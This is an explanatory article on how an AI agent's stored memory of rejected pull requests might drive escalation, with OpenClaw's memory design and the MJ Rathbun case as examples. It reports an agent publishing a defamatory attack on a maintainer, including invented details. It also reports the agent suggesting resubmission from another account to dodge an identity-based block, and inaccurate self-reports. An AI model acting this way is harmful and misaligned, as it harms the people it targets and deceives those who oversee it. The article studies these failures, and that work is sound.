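# How an AI agent's stored memory of past rejections can drive escalation

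## What an agent keeps between sessions

An AI agent is a language model that works inside a program able to carry out its decisions, such as posting a comment or changing a file, with little supervision. Many agents keep notes on what they did, whom they dealt with, how disputes ended and sometimes what character the agent should have. The program gives these notes back to the model days or weeks later. Users mostly want this, because an assistant is more useful when it has a record of earlier work. But if a person turns down an agent's request or offer and the agent records the rejection, that record might push the agent towards more aggressive tactics against that person next time. Judging whether stored memory has this effect starts with knowing what an agent stores and how the stored text gets back to the model.

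Open-source software is a convenient setting for the question because anyone, including an AI agent, can submit a proposed change, known as a pull request, to an open-source project. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project, then accepts the pull request or rejects it by closing it.

### Why the model itself remembers nothing

Training fixes a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns one text into the next. Ordinary use does not alter them. Everything particular to the task at hand sits in the context, which is the text the model has in front of it when it produces its next output, and when the run ends the context goes. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, treat memory systems as a remedy for this "inherent statelessness". They write an agent's choice of action as

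$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

At step *t*, the model, with its frozen parameters *θ*, produces an action *a* that depends on the fixed instructions *I*, the current observation *o* and a piece of memory *m*. A retrieval step picks *m* from *M*, the whole store of saved text, which lies outside the model. A saved note can affect the model's output only if it reaches the context, where it is one more passage of text beside the instructions and the latest messages. In principle, a researcher can therefore test the claim about refusals by deleting the note, running the same model on the same situation many times, and checking whether its behaviour changes.

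The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and schedule. A session is one continuous run of the model, and persistent memory is text that the scaffold saves in one session and puts into the context of later ones. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how persistent memory complicates safety checks. An ordinary agent resets after each task, so a designer can check its safety one task at a time by confirming that the prompt is clean and the agent has permission for its tool calls. Those checks are no longer enough once saved text can influence or authorise later actions. Besides notes, the survey counts ledgers of unfinished tasks and the conditions that trigger an agent to act unprompted as stored state. Both matter here because a refused request usually leaves a task unfinished.

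### The files in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a widely used scaffold that people run on their own machines. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* documents the case of MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a maintainer who had rejected its code. OpenClaw's memory consists mainly of plain text files in a folder called the workspace, and a user can open any of them in a text editor. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model has no memory beyond what the agent or the scaffold saves to disk.

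The table gives the default arrangement as of late 2026.

| Store | Contents | When it enters the context | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md (the identity file) | Persona, tone, boundaries | Every session | User and agent; the agent should tell the user |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, conventions, lessons | Every session | User and agent |
| USER.md | The user's preferences, relationships and active projects | Every session | User and agent |
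| MEMORY.md | Curated long-term notes: lasting facts, decisions, lessons | Start of the main private session, never in group chats | User, agent and a nightly background process |
| Daily notes, one file per date | Running log of events and observations | Today's and yesterday's when the user resets the conversation; older ones through search | User and agent, with an automatic prompt to save |
| Job scratch | Short working notes for one scheduled job | Each run of that job | User, and the agent during the run |

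The agent doesn't choose whether to read the files that load every session. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the scaffold copies them into the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the context, on the first turn of a new session and trims any that are too long. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's account of running such agents in early 2026, stresses that the text of SOUL.md is already there before the model produces anything. But the agent has to search for an old daily note, and it will search only if something in the present situation prompts a query. The file in which a sentence about a maintainer is stored therefore strongly affects how often the agent will see it.

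The identity file most obviously affects temperament. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using it for opinions and the "default level of bluntness", and advises against including a life story or a log of changes. The default text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* is mild, and includes an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody requested. It ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve", so the agent may rewrite the description of itself that every later session starts from.

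AGENTS.md governs what the agent writes down. Under the default instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, an agent should record lessons in AGENTS.md itself or in a skill (a file of instructions for a particular kind of task), document mistakes so as not to repeat them, and keep unfinished objectives open when something blocks them. A closed pull request could count as an event, a lesson, a mistake or a blocked objective, and the agent decides which. The July 2026 version, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, also included an invitation to save thoughts and opinions in the agent's long-term notes. The current wording drops that invitation and covers events, decisions, lessons and durable facts, but an agent could still file its opinion of a maintainer under "lessons".

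Two automatic processes add to what the agent saves by choice. When a conversation grows too long for the context, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary. Just before that, it runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important to the daily note. At 3 a.m. each night, a background process also reviews recent notes and copies some of them into MEMORY.md. According to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, a note must pass several thresholds, including how often searches have returned it, and the process leaves out anything it classes as coming from an untrusted source. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* adds that the process skips whatever the agent produced in scheduled runs. If an agent did all its GitHub work in scheduled runs, the process would therefore not copy its notes about rejections into MEMORY.md, though the agent could still edit the files directly.

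Without a timer, an agent sits idle until somebody writes to it, so a stored grievance would have few occasions to affect what it does. A new OpenClaw installation comes with a job called "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation, and users can add their own jobs. Each job may carry scratch notes that the agent can update for its next run. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that this setup replaced an earlier mechanism, in which the agent read a checklist file named HEARTBEAT.md at each wake-up. In May 2026 the default prompt for those wake-ups, which OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* reproduces, told the agent not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". That instruction is relevant to refusals because a closed pull request is the sort of old task an agent might take up again.

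Hermes Agent, a scaffold from the AI company Nous Research, also has a SOUL.md and a memory file. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, a saved entry appears in the system prompt from the next session onward.

### One refusal, from event to next action

Suppose a user has asked an OpenClaw agent to find and fix problems in a library that reads weather data. The agent opens a pull request that makes one function slightly faster. The maintainer closes it, commenting that the gain is too small to justify code that is harder to read. The agent fetches the comment, which adds the refusal to its context.

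Before the session ends, the agent adds an entry to Tuesday's daily note. It might write, "Pull request closed. Gain too small for the added complexity. Ask before optimising here," or it might write, "Maintainer dismissed working code without testing it. Pure gatekeeping. Don't let this drop." The second is a grievance note, a stored entry that presents a rejection as a wrong done to the agent by a particular person or group. Both entries satisfy the default instructions, but they differ in what Ding and colleagues call actionability, meaning whether a stored item serves as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. The first entry contains a piece of evidence and a cautious policy, while the second contains a verdict on a person and a commitment to continue.

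That evening the user resets the conversation, which removes the maintainer's comment, the code and the surrounding discussion from the agent's context. OpenClaw keeps a transcript, and the agent could read that or the GitHub thread again. Unless it does, it knows about the rejection only from its memory entry. If the entry omits the maintainer's reason, the agent starts the next session without knowing it.

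The new conversation loads Tuesday's note along with the standing files. Half an hour later, the scheduled check runs in that conversation, perhaps with a line in its scratch notes about following up on pull requests. The agent finds its contribution still closed. If the context contains the first entry, the agent will likely pick a different bug or ask the maintainer what would be welcome. If it contains the second, a reply disputing the decision fits the text far better. The agent can log the result either way, and a later session will read that log.

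By Friday, a new session would no longer load Tuesday's note automatically. The refusal would keep its influence only if a search found the entry or someone moved it to a file that always loads. OpenClaw has a safeguard that is especially relevant to refusals, because they tend to arrive over the network. If the agent uses its file tools to edit MEMORY.md in a turn that also took in material from the network, the scaffold marks the whole file as untrusted and stops loading it automatically. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes this safeguard for MEMORY.md and USER.md only. If the agent follows its default instructions and writes a lesson about "hostile maintainers" into AGENTS.md, that lesson would appear to escape the check.

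The template's rule about asking before unrequested public actions offers limited protection. The user in this example asked for pull requests, and that request arguably covers replying to comments on them, but it does not cover a blog post about the maintainer. The rule therefore applies to the post, but it is only a sentence in the context, and the model may not follow it. According to OpenClaw, memory can preserve the terms of an approval but "does not enforce policy". Enforcing the rule requires separate settings that block an action until a person approves it.

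### A ladder of tactics

Escalation means moving to a tactic that puts more pressure on, or does more harm to, the person who refused. When a maintainer rejects an agent's pull request, the agent's mildest option is to repeat the request by opening the same pull request again or asking for a second look. A stronger response is to argue, by posting new timing results and disputing the stated reason. The agent can go further and ask someone with more authority, such as the project's steering committee, to overrule the decision. Public criticism is more severe still, such as a blog post that names the maintainer and accuses them of protecting their own position. The most severe tactics are threats and deception. The agent might threaten to publish something embarrassing unless the maintainer merges the code, or submit the same code again from a new account that poses as a human student.

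The milder forms of persistence are often proper. Maintainers work fast and sometimes misread a change, or close it for a defect the contributor can quickly repair. Resubmitting a corrected version is an ordinary part of contributing to software, and an agent that abandoned every task at the first "no" would be of little use. Arguing for a change gives the maintainer reasons and leaves the decision to them. An appeal can also be legitimate if the project has a procedure for one. More severe tactics make the maintainer worse off for refusing, whatever the merits of the code.

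A second request may contain a better patch, but a tenth identical request adds nothing and still takes up the maintainer's time, while the agent can send it with almost no effort. A record of escalation should therefore include the number of attempts as well as the rung. The order of the rungs is only approximate, since a vicious argument can hurt more than a mild blog post, and an agent can skip rungs. An agent can also stop escalating by dropping the matter, working on another project or asking the user what to do.

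A harsh act after a refusal does not by itself show that memory caused it. An agent might write an angry blog post in the same session as its first rejection, before any stored note plays a part. Or its files might contain an instruction to get the fix merged, and that goal alone might lead it to escalate without any grievance. Testing whether a stored note about the rejection contributes means comparing the agent with the note to the same agent without it.

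### The claim in five steps

Put in full, the claim that stored refusals drive escalation needs five things to happen. Any of them can fail.

1. The agent writes the refusal down. It may save nothing, or only the bare fact that the pull request is closed.
2. The scaffold brings the note back into a later context. The note may instead sit in an old daily file that no search turns up, in the part of a long file that the scaffold cuts off, or in a file marked as untrusted.
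3. The note changes what the model does. The model may have the note in front of it and act just as it would have acted anyway, because its instructions or the maintainer's latest message count for more.
4. The change is towards harder tactics. A record of refusals could equally lead the agent to ask first, prepare better patches or withdraw from the project.
5. The agent writes down the outcome, and the new entry strengthens the pattern. An entry such as "public post got the thread reopened" favours another post. But a backlash might produce the opposite lesson, or the user might step in and delete the entry.

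The first four steps are enough for a single act of escalation. The fifth turns it into a loop in which each round leaves the agent's files more combative, and the claim that the agent's behaviour would worsen over weeks depends on it. Without that step, memory might add a constant amount of hostility, or a burst that fades as the note drops out of the daily files.

A chain of conditions like this can be unlikely for any one refusal and still matter over many. As a hypothetical example, if each of the first four steps happened half the time, given the ones before it, one refusal in sixteen would lead to a harder tactic. An agent that collected 200 refusals would then escalate about a dozen times.

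## The matplotlib case and what it shows

In February 2026, MJ Rathbun, the OpenClaw agent discussed above, was submitting code to scientific software projects from the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. The maintainer it attacked was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh, who writes The Shamblog, knew of no earlier case of an agent making such an attack outside a laboratory test. Because the agent worked on GitHub and kept a blog, much of the episode is public and can be compared with the five steps in some detail.

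### The rejection and the attack

The agent picked an open issue, GitHub's term for a reported problem that still needs fixing. The issue was a proposal to replace one function for stacking columns of numbers with a faster equivalent. By the agent's own account in *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it changed three files and cut the operation's time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, a 36% reduction.

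Willison (2026), a software developer who blogged about the case on 12 February, pointed out that the issue had the label "Good first issue". Shambaugh had discovered the speedup himself. He explained on The Shamblog that he had spent longer writing up and benchmarking the problem than the fix would have taken, because he wanted to give new programmers an easy way into the project. matplotlib also required a human who understood the code to vouch for each contribution. Shambaugh closed the pull request with a comment that the issue was for human contributors.

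The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words entitled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's record and found at least seven accepted performance improvements. It accused him of hypocrisy because the project had accepted his 25% speedup but not its own 36% speedup. It also speculated about his motives, claiming in passages reproduced on The Shamblog that its code had "threatened" him and that he was protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh reports that the agent searched the wider internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed pull request.

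The agent skipped steps on the ladder of tactics set out earlier. By its own account, it went straight from the closure to researching Shambaugh and then to publishing, without first asking for a second look or arguing the technical case in the thread. It mentioned appealing to the other maintainers only afterwards, as something to consider if the "gatekeeping" continued.

The timing matters for the question of memory. Shambaugh worked out from the account's public GitHub activity that the agent had operated day and night for 59 hours, from the evening of Tuesday, 10 February, to Friday morning. According to The Shamblog, the attack came 8 hours in. The agent said the whole sequence, from submitting the code to the public fight, took two hours.

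### Two sets of lessons from one refusal

*Two Hours of War*, the agent's second post about the dispute, reads like a work report. Under "What I Learned", the agent listed four lessons: gatekeeping is real; research is "weaponizable", since a contributor's history can expose hypocrisy; public records matter, because blog posts permanently document bad behaviour; and "Fight back", which it explained as not accepting discrimination quietly. Its next steps were to watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider the appeal, keep contributing, and document future incidents to "build a case for AI contributor rights".

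When the agent wrote this, it had gained nothing from the attack. The pull request was still closed, and the agent was waiting to see whether Shambaugh would answer. It nevertheless saved the tactic as a lesson, endorsing its own conduct before it had any results, whereas an agent that repeats whatever worked would at least depend on them.

The format probably came from the person who ran the agent, its operator, who had told it to blog often, reflect on improvements and document its dealings on GitHub. Its routine posts use much the same headings. In *Evening Ops* (Rathbun, 2026), for instance, the lesson was that a title underline one character too short can break a documentation build. An agent that has to draw a lesson from each day's work will draw one from a refusal too. But nothing in the operator's instruction favoured the lesson "fight back" over "read the project's policy first".

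The agent soon drew that second lesson as well. It published an apology whose web address carries the same date as the attack, 11 February. In the text, which Longterm Wiki preserves as *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, the agent wrote that it had "crossed a line" and been personal and unfair. It acknowledged that the project's AI policy reserved the issue for new human contributors, and that maintainers set such limits because of review burden, community goals and trust. It concluded that the right response to a decision that feels wrong is to ask for clarification rather than escalate.

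The agent recorded one refusal in two ways, much as in the invented weather-library example. In the first version, it wrote that there had been no technical review and that the decision rested purely on the contributor's identity. This was true but left out why identity mattered to the project. The second version included the reason, which led to a different lesson. If both versions also went into the agent's private files, a later session could have drawn on either.

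The agent may not have decided to apologise on its own. The operator says they replied "you should act more professional" when the agent reported negative feedback. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, also reported having told the agent to apologise and being surprised that it did, "kind of". The apology is therefore weak evidence that an agent left to reflect will correct itself.

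### The days after

If a stored grievance had been steering the agent, its effects should have appeared in the work that followed. Most of that work was routine. In *Afternoon Ops* (Rathbun, 2026), posted at 11:37 p.m. on 11 February, the agent wrote about adding a comment system to its website and about a file-reading bug in a materials science library. It did not mention Shambaugh. *Evening Ops*, from four hours later, does not mention the dispute either. A more reflective post from 12 February, *Navigating Open Source as an AI Assistant* (Rathbun, 2026), discusses hostility from maintainers, but there the agent said its policy was to leave projects that did not want it and look elsewhere.

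*Morning Later* (Rathbun, 2026) describes two further setbacks that afternoon, which offer the closest thing to a natural comparison. A maintainer of AiiDA, a tool for managing scientific computations, closed one of the agent's pull requests as a duplicate and offered to credit the operator as a co-author of the other version. On PySCF, a quantum chemistry package, a maintainer warned that the account belonged to an OpenClaw language model and suggested blocking it. The PySCF comment closely resembled Shambaugh's refusal because it was based on the contributor being an AI. It came after the agent had published "Fight back" as a lesson, but the agent logged it in neutral terms under "Obstacles" and said it would wait for the operator's decision.

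However, in that post the agent also gave the operator the option of closing the pull request and reopening it "from a different account". If the aim was to get round the warning by hiding who had written the code, that would have been deception, which is near the top of the ladder. The agent only asked about doing this, and its posts do not record that it ever did. Readers on Hacker News noticed the suggestion and also quoted a more plaintive post in which the agent asked for its work to be judged on technical merit, whatever its author was.

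By 13 February, the agent had reduced its account of the affair to one sentence. It wrote in *Week Two* (Rathbun, 2026) that the "matplotlib situation" had taught it a lot about boundaries.

Two days later, the agent returned to the grievance after someone used a bot to open a pull request on its website. The pull request proposed deleting the agent's "attack pages" so that the site would comply with the terms of OpenRouter, the service through which the agent reached its models. In *The Complexity of Community* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent described the posts as "written in anger" and "emotionally satisfying but strategically questionable", and thought that perhaps they should go. But it also asked whether removal would let "gatekeepers win", called merging the deletion a kind of surrender, and planned to archive the posts elsewhere before accepting the pull request. Near the end, it wrote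 that the matplotlib incident "opened my eyes to real discrimination".

This is the best evidence in the case that a grievance can outlast the session that produced it. It happened outside the 59-hour stretch, four days after an apology that accepted the maintainers' reasons. But the deletion request named the old posts, and GitHub normally displays the text that a proposed deletion would remove, so the agent may have picked up the grievance again from that page without using its private notes. If so, its public blog had served as persistent memory, more or less by accident, and a stranger's attempt to clean up the blog had put the old text back into the agent's context.

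### The operator's account and the identity file

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator apologized to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had personally harmed him.

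The operator's statement, quoted in The Shamblog, describes very light supervision. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. Its job was to find bugs in science-related open-source projects, fix them and open pull requests. It set its own timed reminders to check for mentions, find projects and answer comments. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent brought up a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". This removed a check, because an agent repeatedly told not to ask had less reason to ask before publishing a post about a named person.

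The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One clause of the denial, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The sentences around it make a missing "not" much more likely than a confession.

The operator also published the agent's identity file, which opens by describing the agent as important and "a scientific programming God!", where OpenClaw's default had the milder "You're becoming someone". Under "Core Truths" are instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and support free speech. The passage most obviously relevant to a rejection, "Don't stand down", tells the agent that if it is right, it is right, and that it should not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it and should push back when necessary. The "Only Real Rule" is not to be an asshole or leak private material, and everything else is "fair game".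 The published text has no equivalent of the line in OpenClaw's current default about checking before taking public actions that nobody requested.

An agent following those instructions could easily read a maintainer's refusal as bullying by someone who is wrong. Shambaugh made this connection himself, but he was most struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety training, and it includes a rule that the attack plainly broke. The identity file is stored text, so in a broad sense memory may well have contributed to the attack. But its instructions could explain a harsh response to a first rejection without any record of earlier ones.

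It is uncertain who wrote "Don't stand down" and the free-speech line. The file ends with default text inviting the agent to update it, and the operator did not know when either line was added or changed. The agent had also spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it could have picked up things other agents said.

### Shambaugh's three explanations

Shambaugh set out three accounts of how the attack came about and gave odds for each. He based the odds on judgement rather than calculation, but he lists his evidence for each account in The Shamblog.

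Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that the agent acted autonomously, without the operator's instruction, review or approval. The pull request, the attack and the apology all fell within the 59 hours of continuous activity. The research and the posts of around a thousand words came too fast for a person to have produced by hand, and they contained factual errors typical of a language model. The agent did everything through the GitHub command-line tool, which it already used routinely. Shambaugh also found that the agent's posts have the usual marks of machine prose and plain apostrophes, while the operator's post has spelling mistakes, a wandering argument and the curly apostrophes that word processors produce. He thought a troll would probably have attacked again and would not have apologised. The attack stayed online after the apology, which suggested to him that nobody was monitoring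 the site.

Within that 75%, Shambaugh distinguished two possibilities. In one, the operator wrote the combative identity file more or less as published, and the attack was a foreseeable result of carelessness. The misspelt lines, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", sound like a person wrote them. In the other, the agent edited the file over time and gradually became belligerent, and several lines match the style of AI writing. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote a few lines and the agent added some.

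Shambaugh puts a 20% probability on the operator having directed the attack, or watched it happen and approved. The operator is anonymous, nobody can verify the statement, and the identity file could be invented. The operator could send messages at any point in the 59 hours, and waited six days to speak up. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story becoming popular on Hacker News, which would supply a motive, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. Some readers think this explanation is more likely than he does. In the Hacker News discussion of the operator's post, one commenter objected that a human had evidently had access to the blog all along. Another thought the operator's writing sounded suspiciously like the agent's.

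The remaining 5% covers the possibility that there was no agent and a person wrote the posts or prompted a chatbot by hand. In favor of this, nothing like the attack had happened before, and an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. But it seems unlikely that a person working by hand would have kept up regular activity through the night for two and a half days.

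The activity record is good evidence against the 5% explanation but much weaker evidence against the 20% one. Round-the-clock operation shows that software was running, but the operator could still have sent it a one-line message in the eighth of its 59 hours. The difference hardly matters for Shambaugh's purposes, since he was a target either way and regards cheap, untraceable harassment as the main danger. It matters a good deal for a claim about memory, because if the operator ordered the attack, the attack is almost no evidence of what stored refusals do to an agent.

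### The case against the five steps

If the agent acted alone, as in the explanation Shambaugh favours, then the first step, that the agent writes the refusal down, is well supported. *Two Hours of War* is a public grievance note that names Shambaugh and attributes the refusal to his ego.

The second and third steps need a later context in which the note appears and changes what the agent does. The attack can't provide that context, because it came within about two hours of the agent submitting its code. A 59-hour stretch need not be a single session, and the agent mentions that it periodically condensed its context, so it could have saved and reloaded a note even in that time. But the simplest reading is that Shambaugh's comment was still in the context when the agent wrote its reply, and that the attack was a response to that one recent refusal.

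Earlier refusals by other projects could still have played a part by accumulating. *Building My Digital Home* (Rathbun, 2026), dated 8 February, describes how the agent set up its website. *Today's Topic* (Rathbun, 2026), published the next day, is an unfilled template containing "[topic]" and "[main point]". Neither post mentions a rejection. The agent said it had started contributing to projects less than a week before the attack, which left little time for a long history of rejections, though a short one is possible. In the attack post, it described the closed request as its first to matplotlib but didn't say whether other projects had rejected earlier submissions. GitHub's public records could show whether they had, without any access to the agent's files.

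The 15 February post fits the second step better, though the deletion request may have brought the old text back. For the third step, the recalled grievance may have affected how the agent handled that request, since it wanted to keep a copy of posts it half agreed it should remove. The effect was small and did no new harm to Shambaugh beyond prolonging the attack.

On balance, the evidence is against the fourth step. After the agent wrote down that it should fight back, PySCF also refused it because of its identity, and the agent left the decision to its operator. Shambaugh reports no other attacks, although the agent kept submitting code for days. The only sign of a harder tactic after the apology is the suggestion of a different account.

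Several things changed at once after 11 February, however, and any of them could have kept the agent calm. It now had the lessons from the apology as well as the earlier ones, and the operator's remark about acting more professionally. In a later comment quoted by The Shamblog, the agent said that after the incident it had received guidance to work things out with maintainers and not "waste tokens arguing". Shambaugh advises against relying on that comment, in which the agent also claimed to have deployed itself. Many strangers were also writing to the agent. The Hacker News commenter who had told it to apologise had also set out to "poison the context with philosophy". The operator also regularly switched between models from different companies. Nobody has published which model wrote which post, so what the agent wrote furiously on Wednesday morning and patiently that night may have come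 from two different models reading the same files.

For the fifth step, the agent certainly wrote down outcomes. On 12 February it noted that maintainers elsewhere were citing the matplotlib dispute as a reason for caution, which is a bad result of the attack and a reason not to repeat it. The posts show an attack, a retreat and a partial relapse, rather than the steady worsening that a loop would produce. But they cover only about a week, so a slower drift could have been under way without showing in them.

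### The missing records

All of this rests on what the agent published. On 16 February, in *Automated PR Audits* (Rathbun, 2026), it named the places where it would have kept private memory: dated daily notes, a curated MEMORY.md and periodic condensing of its context, which could hold 200,000 tokens (word fragments). It listed these among ways it was "exploring" to improve its long-term memory, so it may not have been using all of them at the time of the attack. In *Monitoring Open Source Contributions* (Rathbun, 2026), from the same day, it was still looking for ways to keep knowledge "beyond session limits". The contents of the daily notes and MEMORY.md are not public.

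The agent's blog posts are a poor substitute for its stored memory. It wrote them for its operator and the public, and any notes it saved for its own use could have been angrier or milder, or it could have saved none. The posts are also unreliable about plain facts. In one of its two posts from 16 February, the agent counted work on a particular change to the chemistry program dftd4 among its recent contributions, but in the other it said the change was someone else's pull request, which it could monitor but had no permission to edit.

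Session logs would be the most informative record because they would contain the exact context from which the agent produced the attack, including any notes about earlier refusals, any message from the operator, and which model was running. A researcher could use that context to run the with-and-without comparison described earlier.

The edit history of the identity file would show which of Shambaugh's two versions of the autonomous explanation is right. If "Don't stand down" was there from the first day, the operator had primed the agent for conflict. If the agent added the line after a project turned it away, that would be much stronger evidence that stored refusals can drive escalation than anything now public. Shambaugh asked for the history before the operator came forward, and afterwards asked which lines the file had started with. The operator published only one version of the file,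 with no record of changes.

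## How a refusal is recorded and recalled

MJ Rathbun's notes are not public, but researchers have studied how such notes change as an agent rewrites them, and the rules for retrieving them are well documented. Both rewriting and retrieval start from what the agent wrote on the day of the refusal.

### Three notes about one refusal

Suppose an agent submits a fix to a library that converts map coordinates. The maintainer closes the pull request and comments, "Thanks, but we keep issues with this label for people making their first contribution. Unlabelled issues are open to anyone who follows our AI policy." The agent might save a record of what happened, a lesson about what to do differently, or a grievance note.

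| Kind of note | Entry | Likely next action |
|---|---|---|
| Record | "12 May: pull request 88 closed. Reason given: reserved for first-time human contributors." | Leave this issue alone |
| Lesson | "Check an issue's labels and the project's AI policy before starting work." | Read the next project's policy before writing any code |
| Grievance note | "This maintainer blocks AI out of insecurity. The fix was correct." | Dispute the closure, or look for evidence against the maintainer |

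Anyone can check the record against the thread on GitHub. The agent can test the lesson by following it and seeing whether maintainers close fewer of its pull requests. But the grievance note is a claim about the maintainer's motives, and hardly anything that happens later could refute it, because a second refusal would look like confirmation and a friendly reply could pass for an exception.

The record is also relevant to only one issue in one project, whereas the grievance note is about a person and so is relevant to every thread where that person comments.

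Real notes often mix the three. MJ Rathbun, for example, filed "Fight back" under lessons. Even the fair record in the table leaves out the maintainer's second sentence, so an agent with only this record might wrongly conclude that the project's maintainers wanted nothing from it.

### What repeated summarising does

Many memory systems have a model merge and shorten old notes as new ones arrive, a process called consolidation. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how this can distort an agent's stored notes, a problem they call semantic drift. In their example, a user likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite leaves out that the spice should be mild, the next changes liking to loving, and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings.

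The record of a refusal could change in the same way. "Closed because the issue was reserved for first-time human contributors" might become "closed because the author is an AI", then "this project rejects AI contributions", and finally "the maintainer is hostile to AI". Each version is a plausible shortening of the one before, so an agent could end up with something close to a grievance note just by repeatedly condensing its record.

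Lam and colleagues measure drift as the distance between the current memory and a reference record:

$$\delta(M_T, K) = 1 - \mathrm{sim}\big(E(M_T), E(K)\big)$$

*M* is the memory after *T* updates, and *K* is the reference. *E* is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and *sim* is the cosine similarity of two such lists. A memory that matches the reference has a drift of 0. Strictly, *K* is a perfect account of the truth, which nobody has, so the proposed substitute is a log of raw observations that the agent can add to but never edit.

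The Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework would periodically correct the memory against that log. If each rewrite adds at most ε of drift, *T* rewrites can add up to *T*ε, but correcting after every *N* rewrites keeps the total near *N*ε. With ε at 0.01, a hundred uncorrected rewrites could produce a drift of 1.0, while correcting after every ten would hold it to about 0.1. The proof assumes that each correction brings the memory back to within a small, fixed error, which is the hard part to achieve.

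Lam and colleagues propose SSGM but report no experiments. They hypothesise, among other things, that uncorrected drift grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates, and they suggest ways to test their hypotheses. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts faster growth when an agent repeatedly summarises without keeping the originals, because a stored mistake also affects which notes the agent retrieves for the next summary.

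For refusals, the proposal has two weak points. First, embeddings largely reflect a text's topic, and "closed to keep the issue for newcomers" has nearly the same topic as "closed to keep AI out". The measure might show little drift even though the agent's best next move had changed completely. Second, SSGM would check each new note before saving it but reject only notes that contradict a set of protected facts. An accusation about motives doesn't contradict the fact that the maintainer closed pull request 88, so it would pass.

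Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens when a model repeatedly rewrites its memory. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory and had the model write lessons from the correct solutions, updating them after each puzzle. By the tenth round, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen to about 53%. When the model instead drew its lessons from all the puzzles at once, accuracy stayed at 100%, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop. Four newer models with full control of their own memory improved at first and then got worse. After 400 steps, three of them did no better than they had without memory.

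Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to rewriting, which strips out the conditions under which a lesson applies. The same thing happens when "reserved for newcomers" turns into "rejects AI". However, they used puzzles and simulated household and shopping tasks, in which nobody turned the agent down. Their results make it likely that a refusal will lose its reason over many rewrites, but don't show that the remaining text will be hostile. A summary could just as well drop the hostile part, for example by shortening "closed out of insecurity" to "closed".

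There is more direct evidence that memory systems can record guesses as facts. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a memory system that extracts facts from conversations rewrote a casual, hedged remark as a confident, dated assertion. An agent then relied on that assertion and gave someone access without authorization. In the same way, "maybe the maintainer feels threatened?" could be stored as "12 May: maintainer feels threatened by AI".

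*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan and Guo, 2026) examines whether consolidation preserves the limits that a claim's source places on its use. Of 49 combinations of seven consolidation methods and seven models, 48 sometimes kept the claim but lost the limits. When agents acted on such memories without source labels, they took unauthorized actions about half the time on average. Consolidating the memory of a refusal could similarly lose the distinction between what the maintainer said and what the agent suspected.

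OpenClaw's nightly process avoids some of these problems. The model decides only which notes to add, merge or replace. The scaffold then assembles MEMORY.md from the existing text of the notes and cites the lines of the daily note that each came from. OpenClaw also saves the previous version and by default rejects any rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the old entries. But it copies only about 160 tokens of each note, so a reason at the end of a long entry could get cut off. It also does nothing about an accusation that was in the daily note from the start.

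### Which notes come back

When an agent searches its older notes, some rule must rank the results. The best-known rule comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), an experiment in which a language model ran 25 characters in a simulated small town. Each character's observations went into a growing list of notes, and the program scored every note against the current situation:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

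Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every simulated hour since the program last retrieved the note. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when it saves the note, where brushing one's teeth is a 1 and a break-up is a 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the note and the current query. The program rescales each of the three so that the lowest value among the notes becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three with equal weights and puts as many of the top-scoring notes into the context as will fit.

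Suppose the agent from the map library example uses this rule and counts real hours. Three days after the refusal, the same maintainer comments on another thread, and the agent searches its memory for anything relevant. It finds four notes, which the model rated 8, 3, 2 and 1 for importance. Their similarities to the query are 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The table shows the rescaled values.

| Note | Hours since written or last read | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
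|---|---|---|---|---|---|
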